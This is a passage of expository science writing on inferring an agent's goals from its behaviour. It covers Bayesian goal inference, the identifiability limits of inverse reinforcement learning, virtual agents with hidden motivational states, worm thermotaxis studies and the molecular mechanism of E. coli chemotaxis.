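The observer considered only places the walker might want to reach. Suppose it also considers that the walker might want to get away from A. With A on the left and B on the right, a walker that wants to escape A steps right with probability 0.8, exactly like a walker that wants to reach B. If all three goals have equal priors, the posteriors after right, right, left are about 0.44 each for "towards B" and "away from A", and about 0.11 for "towards A". Adding the third goal has lowered the posterior for "towards B" from 0.8 to about 0.44, even though the path is the same. More steps would not distinguish "towards B" from "away from A", because every step is equally probable under both goals.

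The observer can separate them by moving B to the left, on the same side as A. A walker that wants B should now mostly step left, and one that wants to get away from A should still mostly step right. Suppose it takes three steps left. The probability of this is 0.8³ = 0.512 if it wants B and 0.2³ = 0.008 if it wants to escape A, so the three steps favour "towards B" by 64 to 1. (This assumes the walker kept the same goal when B moved, which is not safe for an agent whose hunger or fear can change.)

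People also use the surroundings when they judge approach and avoidance. Baker, Goodman and Tenenbaum showed 20 people a red dot and a green dot in a maze and asked whether each was approaching or avoiding the other. When the red dot moved towards the green one despite an open exit behind it, people were confident that it was approaching. When the researchers closed the exit, people became unsure, since a dot trying to escape might now have to go past the other one. In some mazes, the dots' paths were identical and only the gaps in the walls differed. People's judgments still varied across these mazes, as inverse planning predicted, while a model that used only the dots' movements gave the same answer for all of them.

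Like moving B, Pfeffer's poisoned salt solution made it possible to tell apart two goals that normally produce the same path, swimming towards the salt and swimming towards good conditions.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

"Towards B" and "away from A" are only two of the descriptions that fit a walker going right. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) worked out the full set for an agent that always acts optimally. They used a reward function instead of a goal. It assigns each state a number for how good that state is for the agent, and reaching B is the special case in which only B has a high number. The agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does in each state. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of finding a reward function for which the observed policy is the best one.

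Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* goes through the proof of their condition. The value of an action is the reward of the present state plus the value of the next state, slightly discounted because it comes later. The reward of the present state is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it drops out of the comparison. So in every state, the agent's action must lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to.

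Many reward functions satisfy this requirement. One that is zero everywhere always does, because it makes all the agent's possible actions equally good. Multiplying a function that satisfies the requirement by ten gives another that does, as does adding two such functions together. An observer who wants a single answer has to add a further preference, such as favouring reward functions under which the agent's actions are clearly better than the alternatives.

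Potential-based reward shaping gives a less obvious family. Ng and his colleagues proved in 1999 that adding a certain kind of bonus to every move never changes which policy is best. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, state the rule as follows:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(present state)

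Here the potential Φ (phi) can be any function that assigns a number to each state, apart from a technical restriction on states where the process ends. The discount rate γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much less the agent values a reward that comes one step later.

Suppose the walker moves along a row of five places numbered 0 to 4, with B at place 4. It receives a reward of 1 for every moment it spends at B and nothing elsewhere, and γ is 0.9. Let the potential of each place be minus its number. A step from place 2 to place 3 then adds 0.9 × (−3) + 2 = −0.7 to the walker's reward, and a step from place 2 to place 1 adds 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1. The new reward function therefore penalises steps towards B and rewards steps away from it. Going to B is still the best policy, because the discounted bonuses from place 2 add up to 2 whatever the walker does. After discounting, the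 potential of each place it enters is added at one step and subtracted at the next, so only the potential of the starting place affects the total.

A different potential would reward the walker for every step towards B, but the walker would follow the same path. An observer therefore cannot tell from the path how much of the reward comes along the way and how much on arrival.

Under the exp(βQ) rule, an agent that makes mistakes reveals more than a perfect one. A walker that never steps left shows only that right is better, and it might still find A quite attractive, though less so than B. If it makes mistakes, and makes larger ones less often, their frequency shows how far apart its options are in value. Skalse and colleagues prove that with unlimited data from such an agent, and a known β, only two kinds of ambiguity remain about its rewards.

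One ambiguity comes from shaping. A potential changes the value of every action in a given state by the same amount, so the action probabilities stay the same. A second arises when chance affects where an action leads. Suppose a tumble leaves a cell heading up the gradient half the time and down it the other half. A reward of 1 for either result has the same average as a reward of 2 for up and 0 for down, so the cell would tumble just as often under both. A third arises if β is unknown, because doubling all the rewards and halving β leaves the action probabilities unchanged.

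An observer can use any reward function in the set to predict the agent's next step in familiar surroundings. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the observer wants to know the agent's goal, or what the agent would do somewhere else.

### Watching in more than one environment

The obvious remedy is to change the surroundings, as the walker's observer did. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh studied in 2016 how much ambiguity this can remove. According to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), they distinguished two sorts. The first arises because adding a constant to all the rewards, or multiplying them all by a positive number, never changes what is best, so no observation can detect the change. This sort is harmless, since the agent still ranks everything in the same order. An observer can remove the second sort by watching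 the agent act optimally in enough environments, provided that these cover every possible way in which actions could lead to results.

The tumbling cell shows why this works. If an experimenter made tumbles leave the cell heading up the gradient three times in four, a reward of 1 for either result would still average 1, but a reward of 2 for up and 0 for down would average 1.5. The two reward functions could then produce different behaviour.

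Shaping preserves the best policy in every environment, which seems to contradict Amin and Singh's result, but the two rely on different kinds of reward. The shaping bonus depends on both the state the agent leaves and the state it enters, so it is generally not available if rewards can depend only on where the agent is. Skalse and colleagues allow rewards for particular moves, so in their setting shaping preserves the best policy however actions lead to results. An observer who believes that agents care only about where they are, not how they got there, can therefore learn more from the same evidence, but only if that belief is correct.

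No experimenter can try every possible environment, and an inferred reward function may be worthless in the ones they leave out. Skalse and colleagues consider an observer who learns a reward function in one environment and uses it in another where some actions have different results. They show that the data from the first environment put no limit on what the average reward for those actions would be in the second. This result, too, depends on allowing rewards for particular moves. It means that agreement with past behaviour, however close, doesn't by itself justify a prediction about what the agent will do once conditions change.

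### When the agent may be bad at getting what it wants

Everything so far assumes that the observer knows how the agent turns its goal into actions. A wrong assumption about this can mislead the observer more than too little data. Suppose the walker wants A, but a slope makes it step right six times in ten. An observer who doesn't know about the slope assumes that the walker steps towards its goal with probability 0.8, and sees it take 60 steps to the right and 40 to the left. Each of the 20 extra steps to the right multiplies the odds on B by four, which brings them to more than a trillion to one. Further steps will make the observer even more certain of the wrong goal.

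The formula with β accounts for random mistakes but not for systematic ones, which people often make. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) treats this as a second basic difficulty, alongside the fact that many rewards match the same behaviour, because the true relation between what people prefer and what they do is very complicated.

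One might therefore try to infer the agent's competence along with its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann, who were interested in machines that learn what people want by watching them, asked whether this is possible. They use the word "planner" for whatever turns a reward function into a policy, whether it is perfect, biased or hopeless. The observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward function from it.

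Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because for any behaviour there is a possible planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour. The natural objection is that such a planner is a ridiculous hypothesis, so the observer should choose the simplest combination of planner and reward function that fits the behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest combination of planner and reward function does not help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the combination. Any combination that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. Some silly combinations are hardly any longer. In one, the agent wants nothing and simply does what it does. In another, it wants to make exactly the movements it makes,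 and makes them perfectly. Schachner and Carey's dancers raised this second combination as a difficulty for the teleological stance, and here a preference for simplicity favours it.

A sensible account of a person, by contrast, is probably long. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people were willing to pay for goods. A full account would have to include this bias and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part of the argument is a conjecture. The measure of length also depends on the programming language. The argument is much less persuasive for simple agents. "It wants B and is fairly good at getting there" is about as short as "it steps towards B four times in five", so simplicity gives little reason to prefer either description.

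Their other example is a problem even for the walker, because reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged. A walker that wants to reach B and steps the right way with probability 0.8 behaves exactly like one that wants to get away from B and steps the *wrong* way with probability 0.8. The two descriptions are about equally simple. They also predict the same behaviour wherever the observer puts B, so the method that separated "towards B" from "away from A" doesn't work here.

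Nobody seriously considers the explanation that the walker is bungling, and people often agree about what others want and when they are acting irrationally. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, and that they cannot have learned these assumptions from watching behaviour alone. The infants' expectation that agents will take efficient routes looks like one such assumption.

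Evolution also gives us a reason to reject the idea that a living thing consistently acts against its own goals, because an organism that reliably did the opposite of what it needed would leave few descendants. Armstrong and Mindermann object to relying on this argument for people, whose goals certainly differ from what evolution selects for. The argument is stronger for a bacterium, but it shows only that the cell's behaviour has usually been useful.

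## Agents whose hidden states switch them between goals

The walker had one goal throughout, but an animal whose motivational state changes, as when it grows hungry, may switch goals in the same surroundings. An observer trying to infer the animal's goal therefore has to work out which state it is in, usually from its movements alone.

### A walker that can change its goal

Suppose that before each step the walker has a 0.1 chance of swapping its goal for the other one. The observer must then allow for a possible switch before applying Bayes' rule to the step:

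P(goal now | steps so far) ∝ P(latest step | goal now) × Σ P(goal now | previous goal) × P(previous goal | earlier steps)

The sign Σ means that the observer adds up the terms for every goal the walker might have had one step earlier.

Suppose the observer assigns probability 0.8 to the walker wanting B. Allowing for a 0.1 chance that the walker switches goals lowers this to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The walker then steps left, which has probability 0.2 if it wants B and 0.8 if it wants A. Multiplying the probability of each goal by the probability of the step gives 0.74 × 0.2 = 0.148 for B and 0.26 × 0.8 = 0.208 for A, so the probability of B falls to 0.148 / 0.356, or about 0.42. If the walker could not switch, the same step would have lowered it only to 0.50.

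When the goal can switch, the order of the steps matters. With a fixed goal, two steps right and one left always give B a probability of 0.8. With switching, the probability is about 0.84 if the step left came first, 0.75 if it came in the middle and 0.56 if it came last. A late step left may mean that the walker has changed its goal, while an early one is weaker evidence about the current goal.

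An observer who allows for goal switches also gives less weight to older evidence. After a long run of steps to the right, the observer's belief in B levels off at about 0.96, and two steps left bring it down to about 0.28. An observer who assumes a fixed goal and has seen a hundred steps right would need to see a hundred steps left to return to even odds. However, the observer who allows for switches never becomes quite sure of the goal of a walker that has only one, and sometimes mistakes a slip for a change of goal.

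The changing-goals model of Baker and colleagues allows an agent to switch goals. Its predictions closely match people's judgments in the maze, but that match doesn't measure how often people are right about an agent whose goal really changes.

### Changes of behaviour without a change of state

An agent can look as though it has changed its goal when nothing inside it has changed. In *Exploring the mental space of autonomous intentional agents*, Pantelis and Feldman (2010) filled a screen with triangles that each ran a simple program. At every moment, a triangle accelerated towards or away from its nearest neighbour. Six numbers, one for each range of distances, set the direction and strength of the acceleration. A triangle might approach a neighbour from afar and veer off close up, which could easily look like curiosity giving way to fear, even though the six numbers stayed the same and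 only the distance had changed.

Pantelis and Feldman made twelve such programs with random settings and asked which ones people found alike. Eight students watched 220 scenes of 15 seconds each and judged whether a white triangle was behaving more like the red ones or the blue ones. Seven others steered a disc among the triangles with a mouse and picked out the colour that behaved least like the other two. For each experiment, the researchers used these answers to draw a map of the twelve programs, with those judged similar placed close together.

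In both experiments, one axis of the map correlated with what a triangle did when its nearest neighbour was between 10 and 17.5 body lengths away (absolute correlations of 0.80 and 0.62). Triangles were at that range less often than at three of the other five, so people weren't simply judging by what they saw most. In a third experiment, seven students rated triangles from hostile to friendly, and Pantelis and Feldman suggest that the reaction at this critical distance contributes to that impression. The groups were small, and few of the viewers' similarity judgments in the first experiment obviously agreed with one another.

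Viewers saw "personalities" in agents that had no motivational states. A change in behaviour is evidence of a hidden switch only if the surroundings stayed the same or the observer has accounted for how they changed.

### Naming the hidden state

To score observers' answers, an experimenter needs agents whose goals are recorded at every moment. Pantelis, Feldman and colleagues at Rutgers University built a virtual world of such agents, called Independent Mobile Personalities (IMPs). *Perceiving intentions and goals within virtual worlds*, from IGERT, a graduate training programme funded by the US National Science Foundation, describes the set-up. Each IMP is a coloured triangle that moves among square obstacles and round pieces of food. It competes with the other IMPs for food and earns points by finding it and carrying it back to its own store.

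An IMP has a simulated eye with a limited field of view, so it doesn't know everything that the viewer can see. The eye detects colour and works out distance by comparing views of the same object from different angles. The IMP also remembers the recent past. At any moment its program is in one of four states: exploring, gathering food, attacking another IMP or fleeing from one. These are motivational states in the sense used here, because an IMP that sees both food and a rival can act quite differently depending on its state.

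Viewers watched the IMPs and tried to name the current state of one of them. *Perception of intentions and mental states in autonomous virtual agents* (Pantelis, Cholewiak and colleagues, 2011) presented an early version of the experiment. According to IGERT's *Intentions in virtual environments*, viewers were right 52% of the time, compared with 25% from guessing at random among the four states.

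Random guessing is a rather weak baseline. If the IMPs spent half their time exploring, for example, a viewer who always answered "exploring" would score 50% without having noticed anything. The researchers also let viewers make up their own categories of behaviour, and the moments when viewers saw a change of category correlated with the moments when the program changed state. This result is more convincing because someone who always gives the same answer sees no changes, so these viewers must have picked up something about the switches themselves.

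In the later full report, *Inferring the intentional states of autonomous virtual agents* (2014), Pantelis, Baker and colleagues found that viewers' answers correlated well with the true states and with one another. They also built a Bayesian model of the task. IGERT's *Ability to infer intentionality of living, moving entities* explains that the model combines what the agent is doing now with the probability of each state given the previous one. This is the same calculation as for the switching walker, but with four goals instead of two.

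The model accounted for viewers' answers, including the pattern of their mistakes, better than the alternatives the researchers tried. Its output agreed more closely with the viewers' answers than with the IMPs' true states, even though the researchers had fitted it only to the true states. Viewers tended to be wrong where the movements themselves were misleading, and a model with good information about how IMPs behave was wrong there too, so the viewers' mistakes were mostly not due to carelessness.

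Such confusions arise partly because different goals can produce similar movements. An exploring IMP that happens to wander towards food moves like one that is gathering, and one that runs from a rival may be running towards food. The IMP's limited vision also makes errors more likely, because an IMP that passes food by may be busy with something else or may not have seen it. Viewers' own interests probably matter too. Pantelis found that they mostly watched how an IMP treated others nearby to decide whether it was hostile or friendly. That should help them tell attacking from fleeing, but it is little use for telling exploring from gathering, since neither has much to do with other IMPs.

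Unlike a biologist watching an unfamiliar animal, the viewers who chose among four states knew in advance what the states were. The viewers who invented their own categories were closer to the biologist's position. The evidence for them is a correlation with the true switches, which does not show that they would have named the states correctly.

### Agents that evolved

All these calculations assume that the agent acts more or less sensibly given its goal. In his doctoral thesis, *Using autonomous virtual agents to study the perception of intention* (2013), Pantelis tested whether observers rely on that assumption. He simulated evolution by having IMPs "die" and be reborn with changed behaviour, and the population became better adapted to its world. He then treated the evolved IMPs as more rational than an unevolved control group.

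Viewers rated the evolved IMPs as more intelligent and more human-like. In a final experiment, viewers were also better at telling which state an evolved IMP was in. Pantelis concludes that people expect other agents to be rational, and so identify an agent's state more accurately when it is.

The ratings show that viewers can detect adaptive behaviour. The advantage in naming states is harder to interpret, because evolved agents may also be more consistent, and consistent agents are easier to read. For example, suppose one walker steps towards its goal with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.6, and neither switches goals. After three steps right, an observer who knows how reliable each walker is will give B a probability of about 0.98 for the first walker and 0.77 for the second. The observer is less certain about the second walker because its steps carry less information, not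 because the observer has overestimated its rationality.

A better test would use agents that are consistent but foolish. An IMP might reliably run away from food when its program is in the gathering state and charge at its rival when it is in the fleeing state. Its movements would carry as much information about its state as those of a sensible IMP. If observers need only consistency, they could learn to identify its state about as well. If they assume rationality, they should confidently name the wrong states, at least at first. I expect the second result, because people are so reluctant to believe that a walker is bungling, but the comparison of evolved and control IMPs doesn't distinguish between the two possibilities.

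### Fed and starved worms

The experimenter can look up an IMP's true state in the program, but an observer of an animal has only its behaviour and what is known of its history. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, studied *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long. Worms raised at a constant temperature with plenty of food later seek out that temperature, even on a plate without food, while worms kept at the same temperature without food avoid it.

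The researchers kept worms at 20°C with or without food, then placed 80 to 150 at a time on a plate whose temperature rose from one side to the other, from 14 to 20°C, 17 to 23°C or 20 to 26°C. A camera system tracked the worms for an hour. Fed worms gathered near 20°C in all three ranges, which meant moving towards the warm side of the 14 to 20°C plate and the cool side of the 20 to 26°C plate.

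The inference used a value function, as in the last section, but described the worm's situation by only two numbers: the temperature and how fast it was changing. Position on the plate did not count, because a worm has no way of knowing it. The model of the worm's choices was:

P(next situation | present situation) ∝ P(next situation if the worm just carries on) × exp(v(next situation))

Here v is the value of a situation, meaning the total reward the worm can expect from there on, minus the cost of steering. "Just carrying on" means continuing in roughly the same direction with some random wobble. If a worm that just carries on is equally likely to end up in either of two situations, and one has a value higher by 1.39, the worm ends up in that one four times as often. The researchers looked for the values that made the recorded movements most probable, with a preference for values that change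 smoothly between similar situations.

For the fed worms, the most valuable situation was a steady temperature of 20°C. Below 20°C, warming was better than cooling, and above 20°C the reverse was true. Yamaguchi and colleagues call this part of the strategy directed migration. They also found that a steady temperature had some value even far from 20°C, which fits an old observation that worms often crawl along a line of equal temperature. A model that included both temperature and its rate of change predicted the fed worms' next movements better than one with temperature alone.

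The starved worms' values were lower at 20°C than at the temperatures around it. These worms still tended to move along lines of equal temperature, but they no longer showed the directed migration. Whether warming or cooling was better no longer depended on which side of 20°C they were, so the researchers concluded that starved worms escape by using the temperature itself and not its rate of change. Starvation therefore changed both the worms' goal, from approaching 20°C to avoiding it, and the information they used. An observer who assumed that starvation only reversed the goal would have missed the second change.

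The researchers checked the values they had inferred for fed worms by simulating worms with those values. The simulated worms started at 15, 20 and 25°C and ended up around 20°C. The researchers also shuffled the temperature records to imitate worms that wander at random, and none of the thousand shuffled sets showed anything as strong as the fed worms' two strategies. This rules out chance, but a worm that reacts to temperature by fixed wiring would pass the same test. The method assumes that the worm is maximising something, and it would assign values to any creature that drifts reliably in one direction. Yamaguchi and colleagues write that it reveals which states are "pleasant and unpleasant" for the worm, but a record of movement can't support that claim. The method also captured only gradual turns, and the inferred values had no clear relation to how often the worms turned sharply.

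### Worms without particular neurons

Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the analysis on fed worms that lacked one of three types of sensory neuron. Worms without the ASI neurons, which detect chemicals, went to 20°C as usual and had much the same values as normal worms. So did worms without the AWC neurons, even though these neurons respond to changes in temperature.

Worms without the AFD neurons instead headed for the cold, and the inferred value rose steadily as the temperature fell, whatever the rate of change. AFD neurons also signal changes in temperature, so it makes sense that worms without them lost directed migration.

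These worms may now want to be cold, or they may have lost the means of finding 20°C and drifted towards the cold for some other reason. The analysis cannot distinguish these possibilities, because it assumes that a worm does as well as it can by its own values, so any defect appears as a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem therefore arises in a living animal, but here the experimenters have evidence beyond the behaviour, because they know that they removed a sensor.

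### When a state corresponds to a goal

To show that an internal state selects an agent's goal, an experimenter first needs to show that the state, measured beforehand, predicts which outcome the agent will pursue in the same surroundings. The states in an IMP's program meet this condition because the programmers built them to. The worm study does not quite meet it. The researchers analysed fed and starved worms as separate groups and assumed that each group's strategy stayed the same for the whole hour, so they inferred no switch within any single worm. If some of the fed worms grew hungry during an hour without food and changed their goal, the inferred values would blend their behaviour before and after the change.

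A state that predicts a switch may not cause it, so the experimenter also has to change the state and see whether the agent pursues a different outcome. Yamaguchi and colleagues changed the worms' feeding, and the outcome changed with it, but feeding affects what a worm has learned as well as how hungry it is. Worms fed at 20°C can learn to associate that temperature with food, and the researchers suggest that directed migration comes from this association. Fed and starved worms might therefore share the goal of finding food but differ in what they have learned, with the starved worms having learned that 20°C is a poor place to look. To test this, one could feed worms at 20°C and then starve them briefly at another temperature. If they still moved towards 20°C when hungry, while worms starved at 20°C avoided it, learning would be the better explanation.

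The experimenter must also check that the outcome has changed and not just the movement. Imagine a switch inside the walker that sends it right when on and left when off. With A on the left and B on the right, the switch seems to change the walker's goal. The experimenter can test this by swapping A and B and turning the switch on. The walker will go left to B if the switch sets its goal, but will still go right if the switch sets only its direction. The three plates provided a similar test for the fed worms, since a state that only made them prefer warmth could not have brought them to the same temperature from both sides. The same kind of experiment is possible with bacteria whose chemotaxis depends on their metabolism, because the experimenter can alter the metabolism without changing the gradient.

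Finally, the agent must still be able to reach the outcome it has stopped pursuing. A blindfolded animal may walk past food it still wants because it cannot see it. Hunger is easy to check because a meal removes it and fasting restores it, and the animal's choices should change each time. Removing the AFD neurons changed where the worms went as much as starvation did, but the experiment does not show that those worms could still have found 20°C.

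## How a bacterium climbs a chemical gradient

To test whether changing an agent's internal state changes what it pursues, an experimenter has to know which internal states it has. In *E. coli*, biologists know most of the chain of reactions from an attractant outside the cell to the motors that turn its flagella, and they can remove the parts of this chain one at a time.

### Tracks of single cells

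In 1972, Berg and Douglas Brown published tracks from a microscope that automatically followed individual swimming cells in three dimensions. Lecuit's lecture slides, *Cellular Motility*, reproduce two of them. A normal cell made 26 runs in 29.5 seconds, the longest lasting 3.6 seconds. Its average speed was 21.2 micrometres, or about ten times its own length, a second. The other cell, a mutant incapable of chemotaxis, swam faster, at 31.3 micrometres a second, and its 7.2-second track was a single run.

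In 1967, John Armstrong, Julius Adler and Margaret Dahl isolated 40 mutants that swam well but did not respond to attractants. The mutant they studied most closely created a gradient by using up the serine around it, but did not follow the serine outwards as its parent strain did. They suspected that the mutants changed direction less often than normal cells. A cell that never tumbles cannot quickly correct a bad heading, because it turns only through Brownian motion, as water molecules jostle it.

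In Berg and Brown's data, the chance that a run would end in the next moment did not depend on how long it had already lasted. In uniform water, a single number, the tumbling rate, therefore describes when a cell tumbles. Chemotaxis works by changing this rate. The change of direction in a tumble is not completely random, since the shortest tumbles turned the cell by 62 degrees on average, whereas fully random turns would average 90.

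### Comparing now with a moment ago

It would be hard for a bacterium to detect a gradient by comparing the concentrations at its two ends, according to calculations by Macnab and Koshland (1972) in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*. Bacteria respond strongly to gradients so gentle that the concentration differs by only one part in 10,000 along a cell two micrometres long. At one micromolar, a concentration at which chemotaxis still works, a small volume of water at each end would hold about 60 molecules of attractant, and that count would vary by about eight either way by chance.

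The alternative is to swim and compare the present concentration with an earlier one. To test which method the cells use, Macnab and Koshland pumped *Salmonella typhimurium*, a close relative of *E. coli*, through a mixer that changed the serine concentration in about a fifth of a second, then watched the cells swim in the new, uniform concentration. After a rise from zero to 0.76 millimolar, the cells swam unusually smoothly and took up to five minutes to return to normal. After a fall from 1 to 0.24 millimolar, they tumbled frequently and recovered within 12 seconds. Cells that compared their two ends should have swum normally in both cases, because the concentration was the same at each end.

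Neither mixing at a constant serine concentration nor adding histidine, which is not an attractant, had any effect. In a blind test, two observers correctly identified all 15 cases as a rise, a fall or no change. The smooth swimming did not benefit the cells, because no part of the water was better than any other. This matters for whether chemotaxis counts as purposive.

Macnab and Koshland overestimated the cell's range when they suggested that a memory lasting about a minute would let it compare places two millimetres apart. Berg points out that a sudden, large change in concentration keeps the response at its limit, sometimes for minutes, but that swimming cells never meet such changes in the wild because diffusion smooths them out. Brownian motion can also turn a cell by 90 degrees within ten seconds, so it could not swim straight for a minute.

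Segall, Block and Berg (1986), in *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, gave cells stuck to glass much smaller stimuli, brief pulses of attractant from a pipette. Berg's "happiness" is based on these measurements. After a pulse, the motor spent more time than usual turning in the direction that produces runs for about a second, then less than usual for about three seconds, and the two effects were equal in size. A steady concentration is like an endless series of pulses whose effects cancel out, so the motor responds only to changes.

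For a cell swimming straight at 20 micrometres a second, this means comparing places roughly 40 micrometres apart. In Macnab and Koshland's gentle gradient, the two concentrations would differ by only one part in 500, but that is 20 times the difference between the cell's two ends.

*Individual bacterial cells can use spatial sensing of chemical gradients* reports that bacteria crawling over surfaces can compare concentrations along their own length, so small size doesn't rule out spatial sensing. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* is one species that crawls this way, but when it swims it mainly compares concentrations over time, according to *The type IV pilus steering committee*. Berg's explanation is that a fast-moving cell sweeps up more molecules at its front than at its back whichever way it is going, so comparing its two ends would make every new direction seem favourable.

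### From receptor to motor

The receptors span the cell's inner membrane, with a binding site on the outside and a signalling end on the inside. *E. coli* has several kinds, including one for serine and one for aspartate. Adler showed in 1969 that the receptors detect the attractants themselves rather than the energy the cell gets from them. Mutants that could not metabolise galactose still swam into tubes containing it, while glycerol did not attract cells even though they grow well on it. This counts against Jennings's view that the organism's metabolism supplies the standard for "error", at least for these chemicals.

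Most receptors sit in clusters, bound to CheA, a kinase (an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to proteins). Neighbouring receptors tend to switch on or off together, so a few molecules of attractant can affect many copies of CheA. *Dependence of Bacterial Chemotaxis on Gradient Shape and Adaptation Rate* (Vladimirov, Løvdok and colleagues, 2008) includes this cooperation in a simulation of the whole cell. Berg estimated that one more occupied receptor raises the share of time the motor spends in the running direction by about a tenth.

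Active CheA attaches a phosphate group to itself, then passes it to a small protein called CheY. The result, CheY-P, diffuses through the cell to the motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise. Clockwise turning breaks up the bundle of flagella, and the cell tumbles. Another protein, CheZ, keeps removing the phosphate from CheY-P, so the signal soon fades unless CheA renews it. Attractant makes CheA less active, so there is less CheY-P, the motors keep turning anticlockwise and the run continues.

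These parts alone would produce only plain kinesis. To compare attractant levels at two moments, the cell also needs a slower process, methylation. The enzyme CheR attaches methyl groups to the inner ends of the receptors, and the enzyme CheB removes them. Methylation makes CheA more active, so it counteracts the attractant. CheA activates CheB by giving it a phosphate group. When attractant makes CheA less active, CheB removes fewer methyl groups while CheR keeps adding them, so methylation builds up until CheA is as active as before.

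Methylation takes several seconds to change, so its level acts as a short-term memory of the earlier concentration, while attractant binding reflects the current one. The activity of CheA depends on the difference between the two.

### A minimal model of adaptation

The return to normal activity is called adaptation, and two equations capture the main idea:

a = f(c, m)

dm/dt = k(a₀ − a)

Here a is the activity of CheA, c is the concentration of attractant and m is the level of methylation. In the first equation, activity is some function of the other two that decreases with c and increases with m. In the second, dm/dt is the rate at which methylation changes, k sets how quickly methylation responds and a₀ is a fixed level of activity.

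In this model, if the concentration rises and then stays constant, activity drops below the reference value a₀, so methylation (m) increases and pushes activity back up. Methylation stops changing only when a equals a₀. The concentration doesn't appear in the second equation, so activity returns to a₀ in both weak and strong solutions, and only the amount of methylation differs.

In *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021) measured CheA's activity in hundreds of single cells by attaching fluorescent labels to CheY and CheZ. By their figures, a 10% rise in concentration lowers activity by about 0.16, where 1 is the maximum activity. The drop shrinks to about 0.06 after ten seconds and less than 0.01 after thirty. This is slower than the four-second response that Segall, Block and Berg measured at the motor in a different strain, so four seconds is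 not a fixed property of the species.

If the concentration keeps rising, methylation never quite catches up. Suppose that over the relevant range a = m − G ln c, where G is the strength of the response and ln c is the natural logarithm of the concentration. If c grows by a constant proportion r each second, attractant pushes activity down at a rate of G × r, while methylation pushes it up at a rate of k(a₀ − a). The two balance when

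a = a₀ − G × r / k

Activity therefore depends on how fast the concentration is rising relative to its present level, not on how high it is. In simulations of about a thousand cells, *Quantitative Modeling of Escherichia coli Chemotactic Motion* finds that cells drift at a constant speed where the concentration rises by the same proportion every millimetre, as this relation would suggest.

### Evidence for the model

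A cell could also return to the same activity because the rates of its reactions happened to match, but a small change in the amount of one protein would upset the balance. In *Robustness in simple biochemical networks* (1997), Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler showed how a cell could avoid this problem. In their model, CheB removes methyl groups only from active receptors, while CheR works at a constant rate. Methylation then depends on activity alone, as in the second equation above. When they varied the model's reaction rates and protein levels, adaptation remained almost exact.

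Uri Alon and colleagues tested the prediction in living cells in *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis* (1999). They altered the amounts of the chemotaxis proteins, raising CheR to as much as about fifty times its normal level, and compared how often cells tumbled before attractant was added and after they had adapted to it. The usual tumbling rate and the time needed to adapt changed a great deal, but the precision of adaptation did not. This is strong evidence that precise adaptation does not depend on a lucky match of rates, because such large changes should have destroyed the match.

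In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (2000), Tau-Mu Yi and colleagues identified the principle behind this as integral feedback, which engineers use to make a machine hold a set value despite a constant disturbance. The controller adds up the error over time and keeps correcting until the error is zero. Methylation does the same, because m changes by the accumulated difference between a₀ and a. Yi and colleagues argued that any mechanism that adapts exactly, and keeps doing so when its parameters change, must contain some form of integral feedback. This makes it very likely that *E. coli* has such feedback, but it doesn't show that Barkai and Leibler had the molecular details right.

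The model is an idealisation. Each receptor has only a few sites for methyl groups, so m can't rise for ever. Berg and Brown found in 1972 that adding serine evenly to the water made runs much longer. In the model, this can happen only while the cells are still adapting.

### From longer runs to drift

A small bias in run length makes a cell drift up the gradient. Suppose a cell moving in one dimension swims at 20 micrometres a second, with runs that average 1.1 seconds up the gradient and 0.9 seconds down it. One average run in each direction takes it 22 micrometres up and 18 down, so it gains 4 micrometres in 2 seconds, a net speed of 2 micrometres a second.

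Runs down the gradient keep their usual length. The figures above are based on shorter runs, as Macnab and Koshland thought, so it would be more realistic to use 1.2 seconds up and 1.0 second down. With a tenth of a second for each tumble, the drift is then 1.7 micrometres a second. Berg's simulation in three dimensions happens to give the same figure, about 8% of the swimming speed. Mattingly and colleagues measured the drift speed of real cells in four gentle gradients. It increased in proportion to the steepness, from about 0.4 to 1.7 micrometres a second.

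A drift this slow is hard to see in a single cell. Suppose that, in the original example, every tumble sends the cell up or down with equal probability and that run lengths vary as Berg and Brown found. After 100 seconds, the average cell has climbed 200 micrometres, with a standard deviation of about 280. Roughly one cell in four is then below its starting point, compared with about one in 25 after ten minutes. An observer who wants to attribute a goal to *E. coli* therefore needs to watch one cell for a long time or watch many cells. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) accordingly bases its persistence scores on many movements.

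### Where climbing fails

Segall, Block and Berg also tested mutants without CheR and CheB. These mutants responded to the past second much as normal cells do but did not subtract the three seconds before it. After a small, sudden rise in attractant, their motors did not return to normal during the observations, which lasted up to 12 seconds. In the model, k is zero for these mutants, so activity follows the concentration. When the rise lasted longer, however, they partly adapted over more than 30 seconds, which the minimal model does not explain.

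A longer memory would not help either. In mutants without CheZ, the response depends on at least the past 40 seconds. A normal cell would make dozens of runs in many directions in that time, so the comparison would give it little information about its current run.

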